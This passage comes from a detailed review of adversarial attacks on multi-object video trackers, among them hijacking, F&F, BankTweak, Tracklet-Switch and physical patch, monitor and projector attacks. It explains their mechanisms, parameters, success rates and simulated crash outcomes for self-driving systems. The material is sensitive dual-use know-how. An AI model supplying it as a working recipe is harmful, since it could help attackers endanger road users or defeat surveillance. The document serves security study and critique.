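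Move-in attacks generally took fewer frames than move-out attacks. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the parked car's motion in the image. From a passing vehicle, a parked car appears to drift towards the edge of the image, so a false speed towards the centre differs more from its true motion. The direction would make no difference in the simplified filter, which measures every deviation from the predicted position. But a real filter lags behind an object that speeds up across the image, and a push against the object's motion probably adds to the lag.

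With a single attacked frame, hijacking succeeded in 10 of 20 clips (50%) at a noise setting of 0.1 but in only 6 (30%) at 0.01. This doesn't fit the theory, because the filter follows a fake box more closely at the lower setting and so should be easier to hijack. With so few clips, the difference could easily be chance.

Jia and colleagues count the frames in which the detector has to be fooled as planned, so the near-100% figure describes how easily the tracker loses its object once the fake box exists. It is much weaker evidence of how often a patch produces that box.

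Ma and colleagues tested the attacks end to end on BDD100K clips, using the tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Jia and colleagues' original attack succeeded in 24.8% of cases with three detectors and in 8.3% with YOLOX. Ma and colleagues' version reached 99.4% and 90%, respectively, and in some settings did almost as well as a hypothetical attacker who can place boxes at will. Both sets of numbers are compatible, because overlap matching was as weak as Jia and colleagues had found, but their method of producing the fake box often failed.

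The wider test of *ControlLoc* covered 40 clips from BDD100K and KITTI, four detectors and four trackers. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of runs, and successful runs took 2.8 frames on average. The patches covered about 12% of the target vehicle's pixels. Ma and colleagues later printed such patches and tried them on a real car. The conference version, Ma (2025), followed in October 2025.

The choice of tracker made little difference. In 160 runs per tracker, the attack failed five times against Apollo's tracker, four times against StrongSORT, twice against BoT-SORT and once against ByteTrack. Ma and colleagues suggest that StrongSORT benefits from a filter that adapts its noise setting to the confidence of each box. This is doubtful, since the filter gives more weight to confident boxes and the attack gives the fake box a high confidence. A gap of three runs is also too small to need an explanation.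 The more important result is that StrongSORT's appearance matching did not stop the attack. A slightly shifted box still shows mostly the same car, so its appearance feature may barely change.

### Surrounding the object with false boxes

Hijacking moves one box for each object, which suits an attacker who wants to mislead a car about the vehicle ahead but works less well on a crowd. Zhou, Ye and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack* that when the attacker shifts every person's box at once, moving neighbouring boxes requires conflicting changes to the same pixels. Many of the shifted boxes also lie so close together that non-maximum suppression, the detector's removal of duplicates, deletes them.

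The F&F attack, named after the false negatives and false positives it combines, erases each true box and puts four false ones around it. Each false box is 80% as wide and as tall as the original, and its centre is shifted left or right by 20% of the original's width and up or down by 20% of its height. For a person whose box measures 100 by 200 pixels, the false boxes measure 80 by 160, and their centres are shifted 20 pixels horizontally and 40 vertically.

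The false boxes are sized to overlap the original enough for the tracker to match them, but overlap one another little enough for the detector to keep them. Each has an IoU of 0.43 with the original, above the matching thresholds of 0.1 for ByteTrack and 0.3 for SORT in this experiment. Neighbouring false boxes have an IoU of 0.33 with each other, and the detector deletes duplicates only above 0.7.

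Suppose a person has track 1. In the attacked frames the true box is missing, so one of the false boxes inherits number 1. The other three match nothing and start new tracks, say 2, 3 and 4. When the attack stops, the false boxes vanish, the true box returns, and four tracks compete for it. If track 3 fits best, the person is now number 3. Zhou and colleagues state four conditions for such a switch:

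1. The old track matches some false box, a.
2. The returning true box is similar enough to some false box, b, to match the track that began there.
3. a and b are different boxes.
4. The true box fits the track from b better than it fits the old track.

The first false box helps meet the last condition, because it shifts the old track and gives it a false speed, as in hijacking. The attacker doesn't have to calculate that effect or run the tracker, only fool the detector. The ordinary competition between tracks then mixes up the identities.

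If all four tracks had an equal chance, the person's ID number would change in three cases out of four. Zhou and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate with CenterTrack, a tracker that links the centres of boxes and has no Kalman filter.

| Identities switched | MOT17, hijacking | MOT17, F&F | MOT20, hijacking | MOT20, F&F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack, three attacked frames | 68.17% | 85.00% | 57.97% | 88.56% |
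| SORT, three attacked frames | 68.03% | 78.29% | 58.92% | 87.59% |
| CenterTrack, one attacked frame | 25.12% | 74.38% | 37.09% | 75.09% |

Hijacking did worse in the denser crowds of MOT20 against both trackers that use a Kalman filter, and F&F did better. In a crowd, a displaced track can also take over a neighbour's box, so one identity switch causes another. Hijacking is weak against CenterTrack on both datasets because that tracker has no Kalman filter to exploit.

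The attack on ByteTrack causes real identity errors. On MOT17, with the attacked frames left out of the scores, the association score (AssA) fell from 85.50 to 60.63, while the detection score (DetA) fell only from 66.67 to 63.83. On MOT20, the number of different identities that ByteTrack reported rose from about 20,100 to 37,300.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to hijacking, which Jia and colleagues designed to use a patch against a single vehicle. Here both attacks changed the whole image and targeted everyone in it. But hijacking also had an advantage that F&F lacked, because after each frame it could check which people had already lost their tracks and concentrate on the rest.

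### What F&F still depends on

Although F&F treats the matching step as a black box, its success depends on the tracker's settings. False boxes at 40% of the original size, shifted by 30%, switched 95.02% of identities in ByteTrack but only 11.90% in SORT. Their IoU with the original box is 0.16, which is high enough to pass ByteTrack's gate but too low to pass SORT's. In the published tests, the attack worked best on SORT with boxes at 60% of the original size, shifted by 20%, which have an IoU of 0.36 and had a success rate of 81.04%. Zhou and colleagues found that boxes with an IoU slightly above the gate's limit work best, for the same reason that hijacking uses the largest accepted shift, so an attacker who knows the limit can do better than one who has to guess. Shin and colleagues argue that a defender can easily counter such attacks by changing the distance limits.

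The attack's success also depends on the hit count. In these tests, ByteTrack and SORT waited one frame before accepting a new track, so a single attacked frame left no established new track that could be matched to the returning person in place of the original. Success rose sharply with the second attacked frame.

The noise setting seems to matter less for F&F than one might expect from the filter example. Zhou and colleagues scaled SORT's measurement noise from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value, and F&F outperformed hijacking throughout. When the filter hardly reacts, F&F can still cause a switch through competition between tracks.

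F&F needs full knowledge of the detector and direct access to the digital frames. In the main experiments on ByteTrack and SORT, it changed pixel values by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the search ran for 150 rounds per frame. With ten rounds and the smaller boxes that suit ByteTrack, it still switched 69.5% of identities. Zhou and colleagues did not test the attack physically, in front of a camera.

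F&F failed most clearly against FairMOT, which also compares appearance. Attacking three frames switched only 4.65% of identities. Like StrongSORT, FairMOT keeps a moving average of appearance features and gives the newest a weight of 0.1. After three false boxes, the features from before the attack still make up 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the average. The old track therefore still resembles the person, while the new tracks have stored only the features of badly placed boxes. When the person's true box returns, FairMOT matches it to the old track.

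Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the weight of the newest feature to 0.5. The old features then make up only 12.5% of the average after three frames, and the success rate rose to 58.25%. In another test, they kept the original average and added a term to the attack that makes the false boxes' features resemble the true person's. FairMOT's appearance memory gave much less protection against this attack, and the success rate rose to 51.14%, or 58.50% with larger pixel changes.

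### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*PapMOT* (2025) confirms that the position and shape of the box are the weak point of overlap matching. It uses a patch that both distorts boxes and alters appearance features, and tests the attack with each part removed. Against ByteTrack, the attack scored 7.2 on one measure of success without the box-distorting part and 52.6 without the appearance part. Against FairMOT, removing the appearance part weakened the attack more. Plain white or black patches did not disturb tracking, even though they also covered part of the person, so the effect came from the designed pattern.

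Another kind of attack aims to slow matching down. The computation that matching requires grows with the number of tracks times the number of detections. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attack called SlowTrack exploits this. SlowTrack produces false boxes that start phantom tracks, then produces matching boxes again before the tracker deletes those tracks.

Limiting the number of boxes per frame doesn't prevent tracks from building up. If the detector can return up to D boxes per frame and unmatched tracks survive for R frames, up to about R · D tracks can accumulate, and matching them to new boxes takes about R · D² comparisons per frame. With 500 boxes and 30 frames, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons per frame, though real systems would fall behind long before reaching those numbers.

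Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can also exploit ByteTrack's second round of matching by flooding it with low-scoring boxes. These boxes keep phantom tracks alive and increase the tracker's workload, even while the first round, which uses high-scoring boxes, looks normal. Such attacks are meant to slow the tracker, but Gu and colleagues also measured severe damage to tracking accuracy.

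Attacks on speed usually targeted non-maximum suppression, a step that some newer detectors do without. *TrackFlood* (2026) found that attacks on systems with these detectors can still cause delays, but in the tracker instead. One reusable perturbation that changed no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255 made matching much slower. However, it slowed the whole system only modestly, and the trackers that spend most of their time on matching missed no deadlines. Delays became severe only when the attacker could change the pixels more.

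## How do attackers exploit matching by appearance?

Appearance matching compares the feature of a new detection with features the tracker stored earlier, and an attacker can falsify either. Changing the pixels of the current frame alters the new feature, and if the tracker saves that feature, its stored features become unreliable too. Tracklet-Switch, an attack from 2021, works mainly on the current frame. BankTweak, from 2024, corrupts the tracker's stored features over three frames before it changes anyone's identity number.

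### Making two people fit each other's tracks

Lin and colleagues designed Tracklet-Switch for when two pedestrians cross paths. Their boxes overlap, so a tracker such as FairMOT can hardly tell them apart by position and has to rely more on appearance. The attack has one component for appearance and one for position.

The appearance component, PushPull, changes the image so that each person's feature moves away from their own track and towards the other person's. Suppose Anna has track 1 and Ben has track 2. Let s(A,1) be the cosine similarity between Anna's new feature and the one stored in track 1, which is one minus the cosine distance. The attacker minimises

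L = s(A,1) − s(A,2) + s(B,2) − s(B,1).

In terms of distances, L is the total distance for the crossed assignment (Anna to track 2, Ben to track 1) minus the total distance for the correct one. If L is below zero, a tracker that used only appearance would choose the crossed assignment. This can happen without Anna looking exactly like Ben. If both people start with a similarity of 0.9 to their own track and 0.4 to the other's, L is 1.0. Changing those similarities to 0.6 and 0.7 lowers L to −0.2.

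FairMOT reads a person's feature from the grid cell at the centre of their box. The detected centre may move slightly during the attack, so Lin and colleagues apply the loss to a block of nine cells around that point.

The position component, CenterLeaping, works on another grid, where FairMOT's detector records how likely each cell is to contain a person's centre. To move Anna's box towards Ben's track, the attacker lowers the value at her true centre and raises it at a cell in that direction. After ten rounds of changes to the image, the attacker shifts the raised value one cell closer to Ben's track, and continues at intervals until it reaches the track's predicted centre or the search ends after 60 rounds. Lin and colleagues move the box in steps because its position depends on separate cells, so they can't optimise it directly. Another term gives Anna's box the size that the tracker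 predicts for Ben's. The attacker moves Ben's box towards Anna's track in the same way.

Tracker hijacking also moves boxes, but it sends a track in a direction the attacker chooses, whereas Tracklet-Switch moves each box towards another person's existing track.

Lin and colleagues tested ByteTrack without appearance matching, so they attacked it with CenterLeaping alone. Their ByteTrack results are therefore evidence about overlap matching, and only their FairMOT results concern appearance.

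The attacker also has to wait until the target has been in view for more than ten frames and overlaps another person with an IoU above 0.2. The attacker runs the tracker on both the original and the altered video, and changes a frame only if the target still has the track it would have had without the attack. This requires a full working copy of the tracker as well as its networks. Most people met the overlap condition at some point, about 80% in most scenes and about 90% in the crowds of MOT20.

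### How often Tracklet-Switch succeeded

Lin and colleagues used the test videos of MOT17, MOT20 and 2DMOT15, an older set from the same benchmark. The frame counts below are averages over the successful attacks.

| | FairMOT, success | FairMOT, frames | ByteTrack, success | ByteTrack, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 93.28% | 4.25 | 89.88% | 4.09 |
| MOT17 | 91.03% | 4.74 | 91.06% | 4.17 |
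| MOT20 | 96.46% | 3.94 | 94.84% | 3.46 |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 95% with four attacked frames on average, but only the attack on FairMOT with MOT20 reached that rate. The averages also make the attack look faster than it is. On MOT17, the attack on FairMOT succeeded for 91% of targets, but one frame was enough for only 14.0%, and up to five frames for 63.4%.

An attack counted as successful if the target's detections no longer went to its original track afterwards, even if the target didn't receive the other person's number. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the attack as giving one of the two pedestrians a different number, which need not be either of the original ones. In one example from Lin and colleagues, two people kept each other's numbers until the end of the video after an attack on two frames, but the table doesn't show how common such complete exchanges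 are.

Nor does it show how much the appearance component contributes. For that, Lin and colleagues attacked FairMOT again with one component missing.

| Success against FairMOT | Full attack | Without appearance | Without position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15, up to 5 frames | 70.5% | 61.1% | 67.1% |
| 2DMOT15, up to 20 frames | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| MOT17, up to 5 frames | 63.4% | 51.1% | 38.5% |
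| MOT17, up to 20 frames | 91.0% | 90.0% | 81.2% |
| MOT20, up to 5 frames | 75.1% | 64.6% | 50.8% |
| MOT20, up to 20 frames | 96.5% | 94.0% | 84.8% |

The attack's appearance component adds at most 2.5 points when the attacker can change 20 frames, but roughly 10 points on every dataset when the attacker can change only five. It therefore mainly helps the attack succeed in fewer frames. On MOT17 and MOT20, moving the boxes mattered more than changing the features, even though FairMOT uses both.

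Lin and colleagues conclude that FairMOT's features do not distinguish people well enough when their boxes are close together. In their example, the similarities to the two people changed places at one point even in the unaltered video. A likely reason is that each box then contains part of the other person. This weakness may also explain why Tracklet-Switch did so well against FairMOT, while the F&F attack of Zhou and colleagues, which attacked everyone in the picture regardless of overlap, switched under 5% of identities in three frames. Tracklet-Switch attacks when people overlap and appearance is least reliable, so its results are weak evidence about people who are standing apart.

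If a frame's perturbation fails to cause a switch, Tracklet-Switch still leaves it in the video. When Lin and colleagues removed these failed attempts, the success rate within 20 frames fell from 93.3% to 87.2% on 2DMOT15, and by two to three points on the other datasets. FairMOT updates a track after every match, including those made under attack, so a failed attempt can make the next one easier.

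### Why exchanging two features fails

DeepSORT's feature bank is an obvious target for poisoning, which means corrupting stored data so that a system later makes errors. A single false entry can cause wrong matches until 100 newer entries have pushed it out, which takes at least 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second.

The tracker goes by the closest of all the features stored for a person, so the genuine ones make it hard to fool for long. Suppose Anna and Ben are far enough apart that their boxes don't overlap, and an attacker alters one frame so that Anna's feature resembles Ben's and Ben's resembles Anna's. Shin and colleagues use example distances of 0.07 for a successful imitation of another person and 0.90 for features that do not match. The swapped assignment then has a total distance of 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14, and the correct one has 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, so the tracker swaps Anna's and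 Ben's identities.

The tracker now stores the features it has just matched. Anna's altered feature goes into the bank of track 2, where it resembles the features already stored for Ben. Ben's altered feature goes into the bank of track 1, where it resembles Anna's, so neither bank gains a new appearance. In the next clean frame, Anna's real feature is about 0.02 from her old ones in track 1 and far from everything in track 2, so she gets her own number back. Ben gets his back for the same reason.

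The exchange lasts only if track 2 contains Anna's appearance and track 1 contains Ben's. But the tracker stores a feature in a track only after matching it to that track, and at this point appearance matching would match Anna's feature to track 1.

### BankTweak in five frames

Shin and colleagues' BankTweak attack gets round this by using DeepSORT's final round of overlap matching, which is meant to recover people whose appearance has suddenly changed. An attacker can fake such a change by making Anna's feature resemble nothing in any bank. The appearance round then rejects the feature, but the overlap round matches her to track 1 because she is still in the right place, and the tracker adds the strange feature to her bank.

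The attack uses two decoy features, X and Y, which are unlike either person's and don't correspond to anyone in the scene. The table shows what each person's feature resembles in each frame and which number the person receives.

| Frame | Anna resembles | Ben resembles | Anna's number | Ben's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | herself | himself | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | decoy X | decoy Y | 1, by overlap | 2, by overlap |
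| 2 | Ben | decoy Y | 1, by overlap | 2, by appearance |
| 3 | decoy X | Anna | 1, by appearance | 2, by overlap |
| 4 | decoy Y | himself, unaltered | 2, by appearance | 1, by appearance |
| 5 | herself, unaltered | decoy X | 2, by appearance | 1, by appearance |

In the first frame, the attacker alters both people's appearance features, producing X and Y, so that neither matches any track. The overlap round then matches both people correctly, so the tracker stores X in track 1's feature bank and Y in track 2's.

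The second frame puts Ben's appearance into Anna's bank. Anna now resembles Ben, so her feature is 0.07 from track 2 and about 0.90 from her own track. She would normally take Ben's number, but Ben repeats decoy Y, which is 0.02 from the copy stored a frame earlier, so he fits track 2 slightly better. The correct assignment has a lower total distance (0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92) than the crossed one (0.07 + 0.90 = 0.97), so Ben keeps track 2. Anna is left unmatched, and the overlap round returns her to track 1 with a feature that resembles Ben.

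The attack depends here on an altered image of Ben reproducing Ben's own earlier decoy more closely than an image of Anna can imitate Ben. Shin and colleagues found that, after 150 rounds of changes, the distance between two features settled at about 0.02 when both came from the same person and 0.07 when they came from different people, a margin of 0.05.

The third frame reverses the roles. Anna looks like decoy X again and keeps track 1. Ben looks like Anna and isn't matched by appearance, so the overlap round matches him to track 2 and adds Anna's appearance to that track's bank. Both people still have the right track numbers, but each bank now contains both people's appearances and one of the decoys.

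The fourth frame triggers the exchange. The attacker leaves Ben alone and makes Anna resemble decoy Y, which only track 2 contains.

| Cosine distance in frame 4 | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, altered to resemble decoy Y | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Ben, unaltered | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Keeping the numbers would give a total of 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92. Swapping them gives 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14, which is lower, so the tracker swaps them. Ben loses his number although the attacker hasn't touched his image and track 2 is still his best match. This happens because Anna matches only track 2 well, while Ben also matches track 1 acceptably, since an imitation of him entered it two frames earlier.

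Shin and colleagues call this a vulnerability in the Hungarian algorithm. The algorithm works as intended and the fault lies in the distances it receives, but the attack depends on its lowest-total rule. A tracker that matched the best pair first would give Ben track 2, and Anna would return to track 1 by overlap. The attack also has some room for error in this frame because, with the other three distances unchanged, the two swap track numbers whenever Anna's distance from track 1 is more than 0.12. In the experiments, the tracker rejected any match with a distance above 0.2 anyway.

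The match in frame 4 stores a real, unaltered feature of Ben in track 1. In frame 5, Anna appears unaltered and Ben resembles decoy X, which only track 1 contains. Restoring the original track numbers would again have a matching cost of 0.92, compared with 0.14 for keeping them swapped, so the tracker keeps them swapped and stores Anna's real feature in track 2.

### Why the numbers stay crossed

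When the attack ends, both feature banks contain real features of both people. In the paper's example, all four distances between the people and the banks are then 0.02, so the correct and swapped assignments match equally well. Shin and colleagues say the tracker matches people to their most recent features, which keeps the ID numbers swapped.

DeepSORT takes the smallest distance in the bank whatever the entry's age, so no rule favours recent features. They probably still match better because people's appearance changes gradually. In the first clean frame, track 2 has a view of Anna from one frame ago, while track 1's last real view of her is six frames old. The newer view is usually a little closer to how she looks now. Each further match adds another view of the wrong person to the bank, and after 100 matches none of the original owner's features remain.

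This is less certain over longer periods. Shin and colleagues cut their videos into 30-frame segments and attacked frames 15 to 19, leaving 11 frames to observe afterwards. If the tracker starts afresh in each segment, Anna's bank contains at most 14 older views of her. In continuous footage it could contain nearly 100, taken over three seconds of walking. One of those might match her current posture better than the view from the previous frame, and some exchanges might then reverse.

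### What BankTweak did to three trackers

Shin and colleagues tested the attack on DeepSORT, StrongSORT and MOTDT, an older tracker that also combines appearance with position. They used YOLOX as the detector and OSNet as the feature network. The attack changed no pixel by more than 4 on the 0-255 scale. The scores exclude the attacked frames.

| | IDF1, no attack | IDF1, BankTweak | Fall | Identity switches |
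|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT, MOT17 | 79.78 | 58.01 | 21.77 | 173 → 877 |
| StrongSORT, MOT17 | 75.41 | 61.84 | 13.57 | 111 → 712 |
| MOTDT, MOT17 | 71.77 | 57.75 | 14.02 | 326 → 937 |
| DeepSORT, MOT20 | 85.80 | 58.54 | 27.26 | 1,821 → 16,669 |
| StrongSORT, MOT20 | 86.63 | 69.38 | 17.25 | 943 → 10,014 |
| MOTDT, MOT20 | 88.93 | 66.10 | 22.83 | 828 → 16,129 |

These falls are large for such short segments. If every person had the wrong identity number in all 11 frames after the attack, each would still have the right one in the 14 frames before it, or 56% of the scored frames. Scored segment by segment, DeepSORT's IDF1 on MOT17 could then fall from about 80 to about 45. It fell to 58, roughly three fifths of that possible drop. StrongSORT's IDF1 fell by about two fifths of its own possible drop.

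The attack adds no false boxes. On MOT17, the detector returned 0.92 boxes per real person during the attacked frames, compared with 0.93 in the clean video. A defender watching for the sudden rise in detections that the Daedalus and F&F attacks cause would see nothing unusual.

Without the last two frames, the attack lowers IDF1 on MOT17 by only 2.26 points for DeepSORT and by about 3 to 3.5 points for the other two trackers. This fits the explanation above, in which the first three frames prepare the banks without changing anyone's ID number.

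In a pure exchange of identities, everyone still has a track, so the detection score DetA should stay the same. But it fell by about 4 points for DeepSORT on MOT17 and by 11 points for MOTDT on MOT20, so some people probably lost their tracks instead of swapping identities. The association scores are also uncertain, which makes IDF1 safer to rely on. Shin and colleagues give DeepSORT an AssA of 48.59 under attack on MOT17 in the first version of their paper, from 2024, but 56.25 in the published version, with the same IDF1 and the same number of switches.

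The five-frame mechanism may not explain the StrongSORT result. Shin and colleagues describe BankTweak as an attack on trackers with a feature bank, but StrongSORT, as Du and colleagues published it, keeps a moving average instead. Even if the first three frames went as planned, decoy Y would make up only about 17% of track 2's average, so Anna could not come within 0.07 of that average by imitating the decoy. Either the tested version of StrongSORT kept a bank, or the damage came about in another way.

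The choice of detector also matters. In the 2024 version, Shin and colleagues repeated the test on MOT17 with three other detectors.

| IDF1 without attack → with BankTweak | DeepSORT | StrongSORT | MOTDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 66.8 → 56.1 | 68.8 → 59.9 | 67.0 → 53.6 |
| FoveaBox | 60.6 → 50.4 | 63.0 → 55.5 | 64.0 → 54.0 |
| DETR | 52.4 → 48.6 | 53.3 → 52.5 | 54.6 → 48.6 |

Every fall was smaller than with YOLOX, and StrongSORT with DETR lost less than a point. Tracking was also worse before the attack. One possible reason for the smaller falls is that BankTweak needs the detector to find both people in all five frames. Each step relies on what the previous one stored, so missing either person interrupts the sequence.

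Altering a frame normally takes up to 150 rounds of computation, which is a lot for live video, but most of the effect comes in the early rounds. In a separate test, 20 rounds lowered IDF1 from 77.4 to 68.5, and 140 rounds lowered it to 63.3. When the attacker could change pixels by up to 16 steps instead of 4, 20 rounds lowered it to 59.4.

### Is BankTweak 11.8 times as strong?

Shin and colleagues report that BankTweak outperforms earlier attacks by up to 11.8 times. That figure, the largest of six such ratios, comes from StrongSORT on MOT17, where BankTweak lowered IDF1 by 13.57 points and the earlier attack F&F lowered it by 1.15. For DeepSORT, the ratio is 2.8 on MOT17 and only 1.4 on MOT20.

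A ratio with such a small denominator is also a poor measure of the difference. On MOT17, BankTweak led F&F by 12.4 points for StrongSORT and 14.0 points for DeepSORT, even though the ratio was much lower for DeepSORT.

The comparison also used a setting that favours BankTweak. Shin and colleagues opened the position gate completely, so that a track could match a detection anywhere in the picture, because this weakens hijacking and F&F with little harm to normal tracking. They confirm that BankTweak becomes more effective as the gate widens. In the DeepSORT code in the documentation of ROS, a collection of software for robots, a pair outside the gate gets a very large cost by default. If Anna and Ben are on opposite sides of a street, the crossed assignment in frame 4 then gets that very large cost instead of 0.14, and they keep their numbers. BankTweak chooses its pairs at random without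 checking the gate, so under normal settings many of them would fall outside it.

This is the right test for a defender considering opening the gate to stop attacks on position, and the result is discouraging. But the test is a poor guide to how the attacks compare on a tracker with its usual gate, where an attacker could still pick two people who are close together, as Tracklet-Switch does.

An open gate also lets BankTweak swap the ID numbers of two people who are far apart, which makes both tracks jump across the picture in a single frame. Because BankTweak leaves every box in place, the attack is hard to notice by counting boxes, but much easier to notice by looking at the paths.

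### What the attacker has to know

BankTweak is a white-box attack on the tracker's detector and re-identification network. The attacker uses the detector to find and crop each person, and the re-identification network to calculate which pixel changes will produce the planned feature. The attacker must also be able to alter the digital frames before the tracker receives them, but needs no knowledge of the Kalman filter. Tracklet-Switch requires more, because it runs the complete tracker after each round of changes to check whether the identities have switched.

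The attack can work without access to the tracker's own re-identification network. Shin and colleagues computed perturbations on one network, ResNet, and measured their effect on another, OSNet. The imitations were less accurate than in the white-box attack but still came within the matching limit, and the decoys still fell outside it. Decoys are easier because they only have to be unlike the two people, while an imitation has to resemble a particular target.

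This evidence is thin. It comes from one pair of people in one frame of MOT17. Shin and colleagues chose the pair because their features were already similar, which also made them easier to confuse. BankTweak also depends on small differences between distances, such as the 0.05 in frames 2 and 3, and less accurate imitations could change the order of those distances. The transfer test measured cosine distances, not whether the tracker switched identities.

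## Can the attacks be carried out in front of a real camera?

BankTweak and F&F make faint changes directly to the digital frames. Such faint changes would hardly survive being printed and filmed, and an attacker in the street cannot apply them to the sky or to strangers. Without access to the video feed, the attacker has to change the scene itself. Researchers have tried doing this with printed boards, screens, projected light and the attacker's own way of walking.

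### A printed board that becomes a second person

*PapMOT* introduced a printed patch that makes the detector report a false person on top of a real one. Both boxes are then candidates for the real person's track. This method suits a printed object because the pattern can stay the same in every frame and doesn't have to erase the true box completely.

The training loss has three parts. The first, averaged over the attacked people, is

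(w/W + h/H) + (1 − IoU(patch's box, person's box)),

where w and h are the width and height of the person's detected box, and W and H are those of the frame. Minimising it pushes the two boxes to overlap strongly. The second part lowers the detector's confidence in the true box, and the third keeps neighbouring pixels similar in colour so that a printer can reproduce the pattern. During training, the researchers also rotated, rescaled, blurred and brightened the patch at random. A pattern that works under all these changes is more likely to work on a real board. This technique, called expectation over transformation, is common in physical attacks.

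All the comparisons with other attacks come from patches pasted into existing videos. The researchers attacked half of the boxes and counted identity switches as a percentage of the maximum they considered possible. For ByteTrack, this was 79.5% on MOT17, 65.9% on 2DMOT15, 53.9% on MOT20 and 38.8% on the driving videos of BDD100K. The patch was trained on images from MOT17, and the researchers attribute much of their success on that dataset to this. The lower figures therefore better indicate how well the patch works on unfamiliar footage.

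The researchers printed patches on foam boards 50 cm wide and filmed three scenes. They trained the patches against FairMOT and tested them on ByteTrack. In the first scene, a pedestrian carrying a board acquired a false second box and changed ID numbers within 30 frames. In the second, a pedestrian carrying a board walked in front of someone else. The tracker gave the carrier two ID numbers and switched identities as the two people passed. In the third, the board stood by itself. The tracker detected it as a pedestrian, and a person who walked behind it changed from ID 2 to ID 1.

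These scenes show that the effect can occur, but the researchers give no success rate for them. In their measurements, the patches worked only at 0.8 to 4.1 metres from the camera, and the board generally had to face the camera to within about 15 degrees. Many surveillance cameras are mounted further away and point down at a steeper angle.

### A patch that has to erase one box and create another

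Tracker hijacking is harder to achieve with a patch, because the patch must make the true box vanish and a fake one appear beside it. In *WIP* (2023), a short work-in-progress paper, Ma, Wang and colleagues pointed out that Jia and colleagues had not evaluated their method of producing such a patch. They also doubted that it would work, because a search that adjusts the fake box's position and confidence together tends to adjust the confidence too little. This work led to ControlLoc, whose search handles one goal at a time.

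Their attacker also shows different patterns in different frames, for instance on a monitor, instead of a single fixed pattern. A simplified filter shows why this helps. Suppose a patch keeps a fake box 50 pixels to the side of a stationary object that is 100 pixels wide. After enough frames, the filter settles on the fake position and its false speed falls to zero. When the patch stops working, the true box has an IoU of 0.33 with the prediction, so a tracker with a gate at 0.3 accepts it and the object rejoins its track. A fake box that appears only briefly, before the object disappears, instead leaves the track with a false speed.

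The 2023 test was still digital. The researchers took ten clips from BDD100K and pasted patches onto the back of a car in two frames of each, tilting and scaling the patches to fit. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with YOLOv3 and 80% with the detector from Baidu's Apollo. They left the physical test to future work.

Ma and colleagues carried out the attack physically in two versions of ControlLoc. In the 2024 version, they put a printed patch on the back of a real car. In the 2025 conference version, they judged printed patches insufficient and used a monitor instead. It played a video with one frame containing a pattern that moved the car's bounding box and three frames containing a pattern that hid the car.

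| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| On the back of the car | Printed patch, 74 cm square | 32-inch monitor |
| Setting | Inside and on top of a parking structure | Six road backgrounds, seen from four lateral positions |
| Light | Dim and bright daylight | Sun, cloud and night |
| Videos | 40 | 360 |
| Success | 77.5% | 79% |

The 77.5% for the printed patch is hard to reconcile with the later finding on printed patches. The 2024 test was run at a single site, and an attack counted as successful if the car's box could not join any track once the attack had ended. Nobody can switch off a printed patch, so the result may have depended on when the pattern happened to stop working. The later test is larger and more varied, so its result deserves more weight.

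It also included Jia and colleagues' original patch, which never succeeded. This result settles the doubt raised in 2023, at least for Apollo's detector.

The monitor worked best under cloud (87%). It did worse in sunlight (77%), which made the picture look dimmer, and at night (73%), when its own glare distorted the pattern. The printed patch, by contrast, worked better on the bright rooftop than in the dim interior.

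In both tests the car, the patch or screen, and the camera were real. The researchers ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recorded clips, so no vehicle reacted to the false tracks. To estimate the consequences, they measured how far and how fast the hijacked tracks moved, then fed those movements into Apollo's driving software in a simulator. When the attack made the car ahead seem to leave the lane, the simulated vehicle hit it in about 72% of runs. When the attack made a parked car seem to pull out, the vehicle stopped needlessly in 96.3% of runs according to the paper's summary, but 82.9% according to its detailed results, so the figure is uncertain.

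A slow vehicle was less likely to hit the car ahead, because the false track could expire before the vehicle got there. At higher speeds, the vehicle was less likely to brake for the parked car, because it could pass before the false track had moved far enough into its lane.

The attacker in these tests knows the detector's structure and parameters and can film the road beforehand, so the results show what a well-informed attacker with a screen can do to a camera-based tracker.

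### Projected light and trackers that follow one object

An attacker can use a projector to change a scene without attaching anything to the target. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on Siamese trackers, which follow a single chosen object. The tracker compares a stored picture of the object with a region of the new frame, produces a heatmap of the places that look like the object, and fits a box there.

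Their attack, AttrackZone, first identifies which surfaces in the scene can take projected light, which excludes the sky and glass. It then computes a faint pattern for those surfaces that shifts the tracker's heatmap and so moves its box. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases on recorded videos, 91.1% in a simulator and 80.8% to 89% in real surroundings, usually within three seconds. Wang and colleagues note that the projector needs a dark environment.

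Success against a Siamese tracker doesn't carry over to a multi-object tracker. To fool a Siamese tracker, an attacker only has to make the false location score higher than every other. Ma and colleagues explain that against a multi-object tracker, the fake box must also lie close enough to the old track to be accepted, and the detector's confidence in the true box must fall below the detection threshold. An attacker also can't calculate a gradient through the steps that create and delete tracks.

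The two groups disagree about which kind of tracker matters more. Muller and colleagues point to security cameras and robotic vehicles that use Siamese trackers, and Ma and colleagues reply that self-driving systems use multi-object trackers. Both can be right, since they mean different products.

More recent physical attacks are also aimed at systems that follow one chosen target. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a pattern on an umbrella shrinks the box around the person being followed, which makes the system move closer. *Banshee* (2026) describes how sound that disturbs a stabilised camera can make a tracker switch to a neighbouring object.

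### Moving so that two people exchange numbers

Patches, screens and projectors all add something to the image that a defence could look for. AdvTraj, an attack by Wang and colleagues, uses only the attacker's own movement to transfer the attacker's track ID to a nearby target.

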